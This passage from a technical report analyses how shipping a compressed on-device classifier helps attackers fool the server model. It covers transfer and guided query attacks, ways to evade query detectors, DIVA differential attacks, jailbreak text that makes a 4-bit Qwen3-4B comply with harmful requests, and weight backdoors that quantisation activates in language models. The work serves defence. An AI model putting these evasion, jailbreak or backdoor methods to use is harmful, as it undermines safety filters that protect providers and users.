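|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.18 or more | 1 |

The weight stays small and then jumps, because 50 random probes are less useful than even a mediocre surrogate. Hong and colleagues saw attacks weaken at an alignment of around 0.3, which is well above the point where the weight jumps. With a surrogate like that, P-RGF begins as an ordinary transfer attack and uses its own probes only if the alignment drops. Cheng and colleagues found that it tends to drop, so the surrogate helps most in the early steps.

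The attacker doesn't know $\alpha$ but can estimate it with few queries. One query along $v$ gives the slope in the surrogate's direction, and dividing that slope by the length of the server's gradient gives $\alpha$. To estimate the length, Cheng and colleagues measured the slopes in ten random directions, averaged their squares, multiplied by $D$ and took the square root. They updated this estimate only every ten steps.

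The P-RGF experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. Against a ResNet-50, the average successful attack took 673 queries without the surrogate and 265 with it. The average fell from 749 to 331 for VGG-16 and from 1,309 to 745 for Inception-v3. Nearly every attack succeeded either way. Fixing the weight at 0.5 removed almost all of the benefit, with an average of 635 queries against the ResNet-50.

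### The results from 2022

Hong and colleagues ran P-RGF with each of their on-device models as the surrogate, and also without a surrogate for comparison. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. The last column is inferred from the other two.

| Surrogate | Average queries | Fooling rate | Implied queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | 600 |
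| Attacker's own ResNet50 | 864 | 82% | 175 |
| Quantised ResNet50 | 14 | 100% | 14 |
| Pruned ResNet50 | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 752 | 85% | 180 |
| MobileNetV2 | 656 | 87% | 155 |
| Distilled NASNet | 1,713 | 62% | 310 |
| NASNet trained from scratch | 1,486 | 67% | 250 |
| SqueezeNet | 1,508 | 67% | 280 |

The surrogates rank in the same order as they do for transfer attacks. On ImageNet, the fooling rate was 38% without a surrogate, 87% with the attacker's own ResNet50 and 100% with the quantised copy, which needed 12 queries on average. Attacks guided by sub-networks cut from the once-for-all network took between 22 and 122 queries and succeeded on at least 98% of images. Attacks guided by a separately trained MobileNetV2 took 1,388 queries and succeeded on 67%.

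Most of the 12 to 14 queries made with a quantised copy are probably overhead. Ten random probes to measure the gradient's length, one probe along the copy's gradient and one query on the original image add up to 12. An attacker who trusted the copy could skip these and send a single adversarial example made on it, since PGD examples made on the quantised model had an RFR of 1.00.

The last column assumes that Hong and colleagues counted each failed image as 4,000 queries. Without a surrogate, 72% of attacks failed, which would contribute 0.72 × 4,000 = 2,880 to the average. The remaining 167 would come from the 28% that succeeded, or about 600 queries each. In every row, the reported average is slightly above 4,000 times the failure rate, a pattern we wouldn't expect if the average covered only successes. However, the paper doesn't explain the calculation, and because the fooling rate is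 rounded, the number of queries per success could be anywhere from about 530 to 660.

The paper's headline claim is that releasing an on-device model makes the server up to 100 times more vulnerable. The raw average query counts give an even larger ratio, 3,047 to 14, or about 220. But the 3,047 comes mostly from failed attacks counted at the 4,000-query limit, so a different limit would have produced a different ratio. Among successful attacks alone, the quantised copy cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 43 on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet.

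Those smaller ratios understate the quantised copy's advantage, because an attacker without a surrogate succeeds mainly on easy images, while the figure for the copy includes the hard ones. An attacker who needs only one of many images to succeed would also count the queries used in failed attempts. Counted that way, an attack without a surrogate takes about 10,900 queries per success, nearly 800 times as many as with the copy. So "100 times" is within the plausible range, but it depends heavily on the counting method. The rise in the fooling rate from 28% to 100% is easier to interpret.

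The attacker's own ResNet50 is a fairer baseline. Compared with that, releasing the quantised copy raised the fooling rate from 82% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 87% to 100% on ImageNet, and cut the implied queries per success by a factor of about 12 on both.

Hong and colleagues' attack without a surrogate also looks weak compared with similar attacks. It fooled the model on 38% of images, whereas Cheng and colleagues' version fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of ImageNet photographs. Cheng and colleagues allowed more queries and capped the straight-line distance between images instead of the change to each pixel value, but their cap was almost exactly the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. RayS, the label-only attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tested under the per-pixel cap, typically needed 328 queries on ImageNet. A capable attacker without the on-device model would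 therefore probably exceed the 2022 figures in Game A. Hundreds of queries are still far more than a dozen, but releasing the on-device model adds less to the fooling rate than a comparison with the 28% and 38% baselines would suggest.

### SageMaker and AutoML

Hong and colleagues tested the guided attack on two commercial services, and the results depended heavily on the server's interface. On Amazon's SageMaker Edge, where the device model was in effect a quantised copy of the server's, the attack needed fewer than 20 queries, consistent with the laboratory result.

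Using Google AutoML's on-device model as a surrogate did not improve the attack on its cloud model. Without a surrogate, the attack fooled the cloud model on 23% of images, with an average of 3,180 queries. With the on-device model, it succeeded on 20%, with an average of 3,254 queries. Six surrogates that the researchers made themselves gave fooling rates between 29% and 35%.

The service returned only labels, so Hong and colleagues had to adapt their attack to work without measuring differences in scores. They also had only approximate gradients from the device model.

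Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can't fully explain why ordinary transfer attacks failed on AutoML, but it explains the failure of the query attack much better. With the probe length that Cheng and colleagues used, a typical pixel value moves by about a fortieth of one brightness level, so rounding turns the probe back into the original image. An attacker can use larger probes, but the slopes will be less accurate.

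The AutoML result is therefore weak evidence that the two models were dissimilar. It mainly shows that an attack designed to use scores and fine pixel changes works badly on a service that supports neither.

### Attacks that need only labels

Newer attacks can use a surrogate even when the server returns only labels. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that searches over directions in which to move the image. For each direction $\theta$, $g(\theta)$ is the distance the image must move before the server's label becomes wrong, and the attacker looks for the direction with the shortest distance. Unlike the label, this distance changes smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can follow its slope.

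P-RGF doesn't suit this setting because measuring $g(\theta)$ even once requires a binary search, which takes several queries to find the point where the label changes. An older attack, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these searches. It changes the direction slightly, keeps the distance the same and queries the server once for a label. A wrong label means that the new direction is better, but it doesn't show how much better.

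Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, uses these cheap queries for the random directions and combines them into one. It then spends binary searches only on that combined direction and on the direction the surrogate suggests, which lets it weigh the two properly. For one surrogate with alignment $\alpha$, the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is

$$\alpha^2+\frac{1-\alpha^2}{D-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right).$$

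For a CIFAR-10 image, with $q = 50$ and an alignment of 0.3, the cosine is about 0.32, compared with about 0.10 for Sign-OPT with the same number of directions.

Ma and colleagues measured how close each attack got to the original image within a given number of queries. The table shows the average straight-line distance on ImageNet. They counted any distance below about 12.3 as a success. The rows without a surrogate show Sign-OPT, and the others show Prior-OPT.

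| Target | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-101 | one | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-101 | five | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Swin Transformer | none | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 |
| Swin Transformer | one | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 |
| Swin Transformer | five | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 |

A single surrogate helped much more against the ResNet-101 than against the Swin Transformer. Ma and colleagues' main single surrogate for these targets was a ResNet-50, which is closely related to the ResNet-101 but very different in design from the Swin Transformer. Combining five public models made up for much of the difference on the Swin Transformer, so an attacker without the company's on-device model could use public models instead.

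Even guided attacks of this kind usually need more than a thousand queries. With fewer queries, Prior-OPT isn't always the best choice. After 1,000 queries against another transformer, ViT, an attack called SQBA had reduced the average distance to 12.9 with one similar surrogate, while Prior-OPT was still at 26.5 with two.

*DifAttack*, a later guided attack, trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate what makes an image adversarial from what it depicts, then uses queries to search only the adversarial part. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many such methods still depend on extra training or on surrogates that transfer well. A company that ships a close copy of its server model gives attackers such a surrogate.

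A provider who ships a quantised copy of its model can't rely on label-only responses to protect the server. The attacker can run PGD entirely on the on-device model and send the result to the server, without scores or a guided search. Hiding the scores helps most when the on-device model is an imperfect surrogate and the attacker has to correct its mistakes with queries.

### Rate limits and query detection

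A provider can detect a query attack because the attack sends the server many nearly identical images. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reduces each incoming image to a fingerprint of 50 short codes and flags any image that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier one. On ImageNet, it detected four of the five attacks tested after two to seven queries, and the slower Boundary attack after 48. When it rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

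Rejecting queries works better than banning accounts, because a banned attacker can open new ones. An earlier detector compared images only with recent ones from the same user and cleared its memory after each detection. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it took more than 50 queries to detect an attack. An attacker with a quantised copy needs about 14, so would finish before being detected.

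Newer detectors are fast enough to catch even that attack. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an image encoder to give similar summaries to any two altered versions of the same picture. Across seven attacks and five datasets, their system detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. It can return its answer to the earlier, similar image instead of rejecting the suspicious one, so the attacker learns nothing new. P-RGF's probes should be easy to match because they are almost identical.

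But every detector of this kind needs at least two similar queries, so it has nothing to compare when an attacker does all the work on the phone and uploads one finished image. Li and colleagues simulated a similar case in which attackers knew the server's exact gradient at each step. Blacklight caught 81% of those running PGD, but they sent each intermediate image to the server, whereas an attacker with the on-device model can keep those images on the phone.

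An attacker who needs few queries can also more easily wait for a defense to clear its records. Blacklight deletes its stored fingerprints every day or two to save space, and Li and colleagues considered attackers who pause until it does. At one query a day, an attack of 14 queries takes two weeks and one of 3,047 takes more than eight years. Rate limits are also weak against attacks that need few queries, because a limit strict enough to stop someone who needs a dozen would also stop ordinary customers.

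Providers can't simply make the detectors more sensitive, because honest users also send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes the same criticism of systems that compare images one pair at a time, and adds that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes to stay below the threshold. Wang and colleagues reported that an attack of this type had defeated earlier detectors, and that their own detector withstood three attempts to evade it. Detection is therefore most useful against an attacker with a poor surrogate, who has to send hundreds of related queries.

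### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many security specialists doubt that criminals would go to this trouble. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network monitor. It explains that intruders don't have the monitor's weights and that outsiders can't query it.

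Neither explanation applies to an upload filter with a close copy on every phone, because anyone can query the filter by uploading an image and can get the copy's weights from the phone. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the situations researchers study do occur in industry, but that research often gives attackers access they wouldn't normally have. Shipping an on-device model gives attackers some of that access.

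The objection is stronger as an argument about cost. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) calculated when a company should replace a model with a less accurate one that resists attack. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are adversarial and all errors cost the same, the company should switch only if it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. They concluded that most companies don't need attack-resistant models.

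The answer changes quickly if successful attacks are very harmful. If an adversarial error is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, Raff and colleagues' formula puts the break-even loss at nearly nine points. Letting a banned image through could well harm a provider more than wrongly blocking a holiday photo. The share of adversarial inputs can also change, because a release that makes attacks easier may lead more people to try them.

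The on-device model also helps attackers who never compute a gradient. Nasr and colleagues noted in their Gmail study that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever one the model scores best. With the model on a phone, they can run thousands of these trials unseen and upload only the version that works.

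## Attacks that exploit the differences between the two models

Some attackers want to fool the on-device model while the original server-side model still answers correctly. This helps hide the attack when the phone makes the decision and the company uses the server-side model to investigate complaints. For example, a phone's filter might let a forbidden picture through. When the recipient reports it, an engineer runs the picture through the server-side model, which blocks it, and concludes that the filter works.

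Companies have a practical reason to check inputs this way. Facebook estimated that its models ran on more than 2,000 kinds of chip in tens of thousands of types of phone and tablet, and supporting them all can take thousands of compressed versions. Hao and colleagues noted that operators therefore usually validate and debug only the original model. In 2022 the researchers designed an attack that exploits this, called DIVA (differential evasive attack).

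### How DIVA works

Ordinary PGD raises the compressed model's loss and ignores the original. DIVA uses the same small steps to maximise the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the true label:

$$L_{\text{DIVA}}(x') = p_f(y \mid x') - c\,p_g(y \mid x').$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the compressed model, and $y$ is the true label. A larger $c$ puts more weight on fooling the compressed model relative to keeping the original correct. Hao and colleagues set $c$ to 1.

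In one example, the original model assigned 100.0% confidence to "pineapple" for a photograph and the 8-bit version assigned 98.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. After the attack, the original still assigned 76.1% to "pineapple", but the 8-bit version assigned 79.2% to "cairn" (a pile of stones), leaving at most 20.8% for "pineapple". The difference had grown to at least 55 percentage points.

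Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly, with the usual cap of 8/255, so the attack doesn't depend on the 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary images on which the two versions already disagreed.

### When the original is private

DIVA's loss requires both models, but an attacker usually has only the compressed one. Hao and colleagues therefore used distillation to build a stand-in for the original, training a full-precision network with the compressed model's architecture to imitate the compressed model on 12,811 images. They then ran DIVA on the stand-in and the compressed model, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the real original. In a third version, the attacker has neither model's weights and builds stand-ins for both.

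An attack counted as a success only if the compressed model was wrong and the original was right. The ranges cover ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121.

| Attack | Models whose weights the attacker has | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | both | 92.3–97.0 |
| DIVA | compressed only | 71.1–96.2 |
| DIVA | neither | 30.3–77.2 |
| PGD | compressed only | 30.2–50.9 |

The second row probably overstates how well an attacker would do. Where possible, Hao and colleagues started the stand-in from public TensorFlow weights, the same weights they had briefly fine-tuned to make their "private" originals. The attacker's 12,811 images also came from ImageNet's training set, on which the public weights had been trained. An attacker would have neither advantage against a company that trains its own model on its own data, but could still start the stand-in from the compressed model's weights, which was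 Hao and colleagues' other option.

DIVA also worked on a face recogniser trained on 150 public figures. The original was 99.4% accurate and the 8-bit version 99.0%, yet the attack succeeded on 98% of images when the attacker had access to both models. In one case the 8-bit version identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognised Cage. In a test on ten people, the attack could get each one misidentified as about eight others on average.

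### Why so many PGD examples failed to transfer

The PGD results are hard to reconcile with the near-total transfer that Hong and colleagues found with plain 8-bit copies. PGD fooled Hao and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet50 on 98.7% of images, but only about 58% of the images also fooled the original model, which still classified about 41% correctly.

The attack settings are unlikely to explain this. Both teams used the same cap. Hao and colleagues took 20 steps of 1/255 and Hong and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255, so the total distance a pixel value could travel was also the same.

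Retraining is the likely cause. Hong and colleagues only rounded a finished model, while Hao and colleagues rounded theirs and then ran two passes of quantisation-aware training on 20,000 images. Hao and colleagues found that further passes made the two versions disagree more without improving accuracy. Their pruned models, which they also retrained, disagreed with the originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of images. Against those models, even PGD often didn't fool the original, and DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time.

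But retraining alone doesn't seem to be enough. PGD examples still transferred almost perfectly from the copy that Hong and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes. That copy kept its full precision, so the result doesn't show whether retraining with the rounding in place has a larger effect. Hong and colleagues also tried to train a network whose 32-bit and 8-bit versions had very different gradients, but found this extremely difficult to do without losing accuracy. Rounding to 8 bits therefore seems to leave gradients mostly unchanged unless something else changes too.

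Other experiments suggest that rounding can matter without any retraining. Costa and Pinto quantised all their networks after training and found that attacks transferred poorly from full-precision networks to 8-bit ones. The attacks transferred better to 16-bit networks, as we would expect if coarser rounding erases more of the attack. But rounding in the target can't protect a full-precision server. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) improved transfer between different bit-widths by using a surrogate designed to withstand rounding.

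A second differential attack provides some evidence from a model that was only rounded, without retraining. In *Spear*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to alter images so that the original and compressed models disagreed, and another to keep the changes hard to notice. On ImageNet classifiers, the attack harmed the compressed models at least as much as standard attacks did and had little effect on the originals. Most of those models had been through quantisation-aware training or other retraining. The model that was only rounded was a ResNet-50 quantised after training. The attack cut its accuracy to 51.7%, and to 20.3% with changes ten times larger. Yu and colleagues didn't list the original ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, so their figures don't show whether it was harmed too.

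Retraining with rounding probably widened the gap in Hao and colleagues' experiment, and the dataset or the networks probably contributed too. Quantising one ImageNet network with and without this retraining, then running the same PGD attack on each copy, would settle the question. Until then, a provider shouldn't assume that quantisation-aware training protects the server, since more than half of the PGD examples fooled the original model even in this experiment.

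### Is a dissimilar model safer?

The linear picture used earlier to explain transfer also explains why both kinds of attack can work on the same pair of models. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between their input gradients, and cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. An ordinary transfer attack keeps a share $\rho$ of the white-box gain. A differential attacker moves the image only in directions that leave the original's loss unchanged, which means using the part of the compressed model's gradient at right angles to the original's. The share of the white-box gain on the compressed model is then

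$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

| Cosine between the gradients | Share kept by a transfer attack on the server | Share kept by a differential attack on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 95% |

At a cosine of 0.90, a differential attacker with a cap of 8/255 is about as strong as a white-box attacker with a cap of 3.5/255, which is often enough to fool an undefended classifier. Most transfer attacks would also succeed on the same pair of models. Making the models less similar weakens transfer attacks on the server but strengthens differential attacks on the phone.

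The two effects aren't equally harmful, because anyone with the on-device model's weights can already fool it. PGD fooled Hao and colleagues' 8-bit models on 98.4% to 98.7% of images, while DIVA fooled them on only 95.1% to 97.0%. DIVA's advantage is that it hides the attack from a provider that checks the phone model's output against the original model. A provider whose main concern is the server can reasonably accept a less similar phone model, as long as it stops using the original for those checks.

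Anyone who runs both models can easily notice DIVA. On ordinary images, the two models' confidence in the correct label differed by 7.9 percentage points on average. The average difference was 18.6 to 25 points under PGD and 56.6 to 72.4 under DIVA. A company could flag large differences for review, though the models' ordinary disagreements would cause some false alarms. It would also have to keep the exact model version that the customer's phone was running and obtain the image. A filter like the one in Google Messages never sends the image to the company, which would have to depend on users to report it.

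If the server checks every image after the phone does, DIVA helps the attacker little, because the server catches the image. The attacker then needs an example that fools both models, which an ordinary transfer attack is more likely to produce.

Adversarial training of the original model also made attacks harder to conceal. Against the 8-bit version of an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD met the success criterion on only 10.5% of images, and DIVA on 12.8% with $c$ set to 5. PGD still cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 22.6%, so most of the examples that fooled the 8-bit model must have fooled the original too. Hao and colleagues suggested that adversarial training leaves less space between the two models' decision boundaries.

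### Quantised language models

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath tested the same idea on a language model in *Jagged Robustness* (November 2026). They looked for a single piece of text that, when added to harmful requests, would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the full 16-bit model refused. They didn't alter the weights before rounding them. They found the text by searching over 24 requests, then tried it on 426 others.

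A language model judged whether each answer really fulfilled the request, and a separate, simpler check looked for standard refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of requests whose answers counted as compliance.

| Judge | Text added | Full model | 4-bit version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | no | 35.92 | 44.13 | 8.22 |
| Language model | yes | 32.63 | 46.24 | 13.62 |
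| Refusal phrases | no | 38.26 | 46.24 | 7.98 |
| Refusal phrases | yes | 44.60 | 80.05 | 35.45 |

By the stricter measure, the attack barely worked. The 4-bit version complied with nine more of the 426 requests than it had before the attack, and the gap between the two models widened mainly because the full model complied with 14 fewer. The refusal-phrase check gives a much higher figure because the added text often made the 4-bit version sound willing without providing anything harmful. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that they had tested only one model family and calculated no confidence intervals. Before any attack, the 4-bit version already complied with 35 more harmful requests than the full model, and that gap is arguably more important to a company shipping such a model.

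Searching separately for each request gives far higher success rates. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model at two precisions and looked for text that made one version refuse and the other comply. Across four older models with 7 billion parameters, they succeeded on an average of 99.5% of requests when comparing 16-bit and 8-bit integers, and on 84.0% even when comparing two 16-bit formats that round numbers differently. But they judged answers by their opening phrases, and the November results show how much that can exaggerate success.

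Both studies compared two versions of the same model at different precisions. A company's server model is often also much larger than its phone model, so the two may disagree more often, and an attacker would find it harder to build a good stand-in for the server model.

### Backdoors that quantisation activates

Differential attacks are easy to confuse with quantisation-conditioned backdoors, which also make a compressed model misbehave while the original appears normal. A backdoor attacker tampers with the weights before quantisation. The harmful behaviour appears afterwards, and the attacker doesn't need to alter any input.

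Such a backdoor is possible because many weights round to the same stored value. If stored values are 0.01 apart, every weight between 0.235 and 0.245 becomes 0.24. An attacker can train a model to misbehave, then adjust its weights within these ranges until the full-precision version behaves well. Rounding removes the adjustments and restores the harmful model.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated an early form of this attack and found that only retraining removed it consistently. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and others, 2024) applied the attack to language models, and *AGENTQ* (2026) extended it to language-model agents.

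In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in two English-to-Ukrainian translation models to make them swap words for friend and enemy. At full precision, neither model swapped any in the test. After 4-bit quantisation, one swapped 85.02%. But the attack depended on the rounding method. When the researchers designed the attack for 8-bit rounding and then used a particular 4-bit format instead, one model kept about 55% of the attack's strength and the other only 6%.

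A provider that trains and compresses its own model faces this threat only if someone tampers with the weights during that process, or if it starts from a model that an attacker published. Testing the compressed version before release can expose the backdoor if the tests cover the planted behaviour. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the well-behaved full-precision model as a reference for repairing the compressed one.

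Testing before release is much less useful against DIVA, because the harmful inputs don't exist until an attacker makes them. The 8-bit face recogniser would have passed an ordinary accuracy test with a score of 99.0%.

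## Similarity unpairing: training the shipped model to differ

A provider can keep its phone model from exposing the server model by training the two separately on separate data, but then it has to pay for data and training twice. In December 2022, Hong and colleagues proposed a cheaper defence called similarity unpairing. The provider fine-tunes a model it already has, keeping it accurate while making its input gradients less similar to the server model's. The server model doesn't change, and the provider doesn't have to generate adversarial examples.

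### The objective

The fine-tuning minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}\big(g(x), y\big) + \lambda\, C_s(x, y, f, g).$$

Here $f$ is the server-side model, $g$ is the on-device model, $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its correct label. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that $g$ assigns to the correct label. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30.

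The second term, $C_s$, measures how similar the two models are on that image. For input gradients, $C_s$ is their cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. A larger weight $\lambda$ makes training put more emphasis on reducing similarity relative to minimizing cross-entropy.

For each batch of images, the training program computes both models' input gradients and the cosine between them for each image. It adds $\lambda$ times the average cosine to the cross-entropy and adjusts only the on-device model's weights. Because the penalty depends on a gradient, the program has to differentiate twice, so each step takes more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

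Two models can be equally accurate and still have unrelated gradients because images contain redundant evidence. Suppose two pixel values are both +1 in every picture of a cat and both −1 in every picture of a dog. A server model that uses only the first value and a phone model that uses only the second will both classify every picture correctly. Their gradients point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. An attacker who changes the second value fools the phone model but doesn't change the server's answer. Unpairing pushes the phone model towards evidence that the server relies on less, which works only if the images contain enough of that evidence.

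### Results on CIFAR-10

Hong and colleagues tried the objective on a copy of their CIFAR-10 ResNet50. With $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty on input-gradient similarity, the copy kept its 91% accuracy. The RFR of PGD fell from 1.00 to 0.09, and the fooling rate of the guided query attack fell from 100% to 15%.

The penalty clearly caused the change, since ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting weights had left the RFR of PGD at about 1.0 even after 200 passes through the data. A copy of the server's weights can therefore move far from the original without losing accuracy, but the training objective has to push it away.

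With $\lambda = 10$, both the accuracy and the protection broke down. Accuracy is at risk because a large $\lambda$ can make reducing the similarity matter more to the total loss than classifying correctly. A model that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.30. With $\lambda = 1$, turning the gradient from identical to opposite lowers the loss by only 2, which is not enough to make up for giving up on classification altogether. With $\lambda = 10$, lowering the cosine by 0.23 is enough. This doesn't explain why the protection also failed. Perhaps the training became too unstable to reduce the similarity reliably.

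Penalising the similarity of the last-layer activations did not improve security. The order of the activations is arbitrary, so a network can avoid the penalty by rearranging them, which leaves its input gradients unchanged.

Adding more penalties to the one on input gradients weakened the defence, raising the fooling rate from 15% to between 32% and 39%. The extra penalties may have competed with the input-gradient penalty, since training has to satisfy all of them with one set of weights.

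### Why 15% overstates the protection

The fooling rate of 15% is lower than the 28% that the same attack achieved without a surrogate. An attacker who noticed this would ignore the phone model and use queries alone. The defence therefore can't push the fooling rate below 28%, or make the server safer than it was before the release.

Some attackers also have their own surrogate. With a separately trained ResNet50 as the surrogate, the 2022 attack fooled the server on 82% of images. The table shows the fooling rate when each attacker uses the best option available, with a limit of 4,000 queries.

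| What the attacker has besides the phone model | Provider ships a close copy | Provider ships the unpaired copy | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 100% | 28% | 72 |
| Queries and their own ResNet50 | 100% | 82% | 18 |

On these figures, unpairing removes nearly all the harm of releasing the on-device model, as intended. But the server model is still as vulnerable as before, and unpairing barely hinders an attacker who has good data of their own. The 28% would also be higher with a stronger query attack, since the version used in 2022 did poorly without a surrogate.

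The 15% is also odd because P-RGF, the guided attack, should finish only slightly below 28% even with a poor surrogate. It measures how well the surrogate's gradient matches the server's and should fall back on random probes when the match is poor, losing only the queries used for measuring. A fall to 15% suggests that the phone model's gradient often misdirected the search. That could happen if some of the gradients pointed partly away from the server's and the attack failed to reverse them. An attack that handled such cases properly should do at least about as well as one with no surrogate.

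### Before, during or after compression

A phone model usually has to be smaller than the server's, so the provider must decide whether to unpair it before, after or while compressing it. Hong and colleagues compared all three options.

If unpairing comes first, compression may undo some of it. Suppose unpairing leaves the phone model's gradient exactly at right angles to the server's, and compression then turns it so that its cosine with its former direction is $\kappa$. The cosine with the server's gradient can then be at most

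$$\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}.$$

For **quantisation** to 8 bits, $\kappa$ should be close to 1 if nobody retrains the model. Even at 0.99, the cosine with the server's gradient could be at most 0.14, so the order of quantising and unpairing should make little difference to gradient similarity. But unpairing a model that is already quantised is awkward, because rounding removes small adjustments. If the stored values are 0.01 apart, a training step that moves a weight from 0.240 to 0.243 leaves the phone's version at 0.24. The provider would need quantisation-aware training, which in practice is close to quantising and unpairing at the same time.

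Rounding alone can hardly unpair the two models, as Hong and colleagues found with 32-bit and 8-bit versions of one network, so the provider has to ship weights that differ from the server's by more than rounding.

**Pruning** disturbs the gradient more. In the linear example earlier in the report, setting the smaller half of the weights to zero gave $\kappa \approx 0.96$, which allows a cosine of up to 0.28 with the server's gradient. That is just below the range of 0.3 to 0.4 where attacks had weakened on CIFAR-10, so a provider that unpairs before pruning has little margin. Any later retraining to recover accuracy should keep the penalty. The provider can avoid this problem by pruning first, then holding the pruned weights at zero and unpairing with those that remain.

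In **distillation**, the student learns its teacher's outputs and only indirectly its gradients, so unpairing a copy of the teacher beforehand may have little effect on the student. Unpairing during distillation gives the training two conflicting goals, since the student must reproduce the server's answers but respond differently from the server to changes in the image. Unpairing the finished student is the simplest of the three options, though it requires another round of training.

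Unpairing makes once-for-all networks much less convenient, because a provider that ships different sub-networks to different phones has to fine-tune each one separately. The provider also needs to consider what an attacker could learn by buying several phones and combining information from their models.

**Compact networks** trained from scratch don't start from the server's weights, so the provider can include the penalty throughout training. The penalty also helps them least, because their gradients are already fairly different from the server's.

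### Where the defence failed

Unpairing was much less effective on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It reduced the PGD RFR of a quantised ImageNet model only from 1.00 to 0.91, and the success rate of the query attack guided by that model only from 100% to 97%.

An attacker's own ResNet50 reached 0.74 and 87% on the same benchmark, so the unpaired phone model was still the best surrogate available. Shipping it therefore still made the server easier to fool on ImageNet, although on CIFAR-10 the attacker had reason to discard it.

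Hong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that unpairing reduces transferability by up to 90%. The RFR of PGD fell by 91% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, but by only 9% for the quantised ImageNet model, and other ImageNet RFRs after unpairing were as high as 0.99. "Up to" makes the claim technically correct, but a provider with a large image classifier should expect a reduction nearer 9%.

Part of the reason may be that PGD can lose a good deal of alignment and still fool an undefended server. Unpairing may have reduced the cosine on ImageNet considerably, but not enough for PGD to start failing.

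Another possible reason is that gradients change direction faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as Jiang and Chen's measurements suggest. The penalty controls the angle at the training images, but PGD takes its later steps at other points, where the angle may be quite different.

The distillation results contain a plainer contradiction. Hong and colleagues wrote that all three orders helped. Their own figures for query attacks show otherwise:

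| On-device model | Fooling rate before unpairing | Effect of unpairing on query attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled ResNet18 | 85% | a better guide in two of the three orders |
| Distilled NASNet | 62% | a better guide in all three orders |
| SqueezeNet | 67% | fooling rate rose to 73% |

The model in the third row wasn't distilled, but the same thing happened. The six-point difference could be partly chance, because separately trained models vary a good deal from run to run. Still, the defence did not work, since it left the attacker with a slightly better tool.

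These models all began as mediocre surrogates, so unpairing had little similarity to remove. It also gave them extra training. The distilled NASNet had room to improve, since it was less accurate than the same network trained from scratch. Further training may have taught it more about the task, including patterns that the server model had also learned. One could test this by giving the same models the same amount of extra training with $\lambda = 0$ and comparing the results.

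A provider that ships a quantised or pruned model has the most reason to try unpairing, while one that ships a small network of a different design may do better without it. In either case, the provider should use the finished phone model to attack its own server, with both PGD and guided queries, before relying on the defence.

### What if the gradient turns all the way round?

The penalty is smallest when the cosine is −1, but a phone model with gradients exactly opposite to the server model's exposes the server as much as a copy does, because the attacker can flip their sign.

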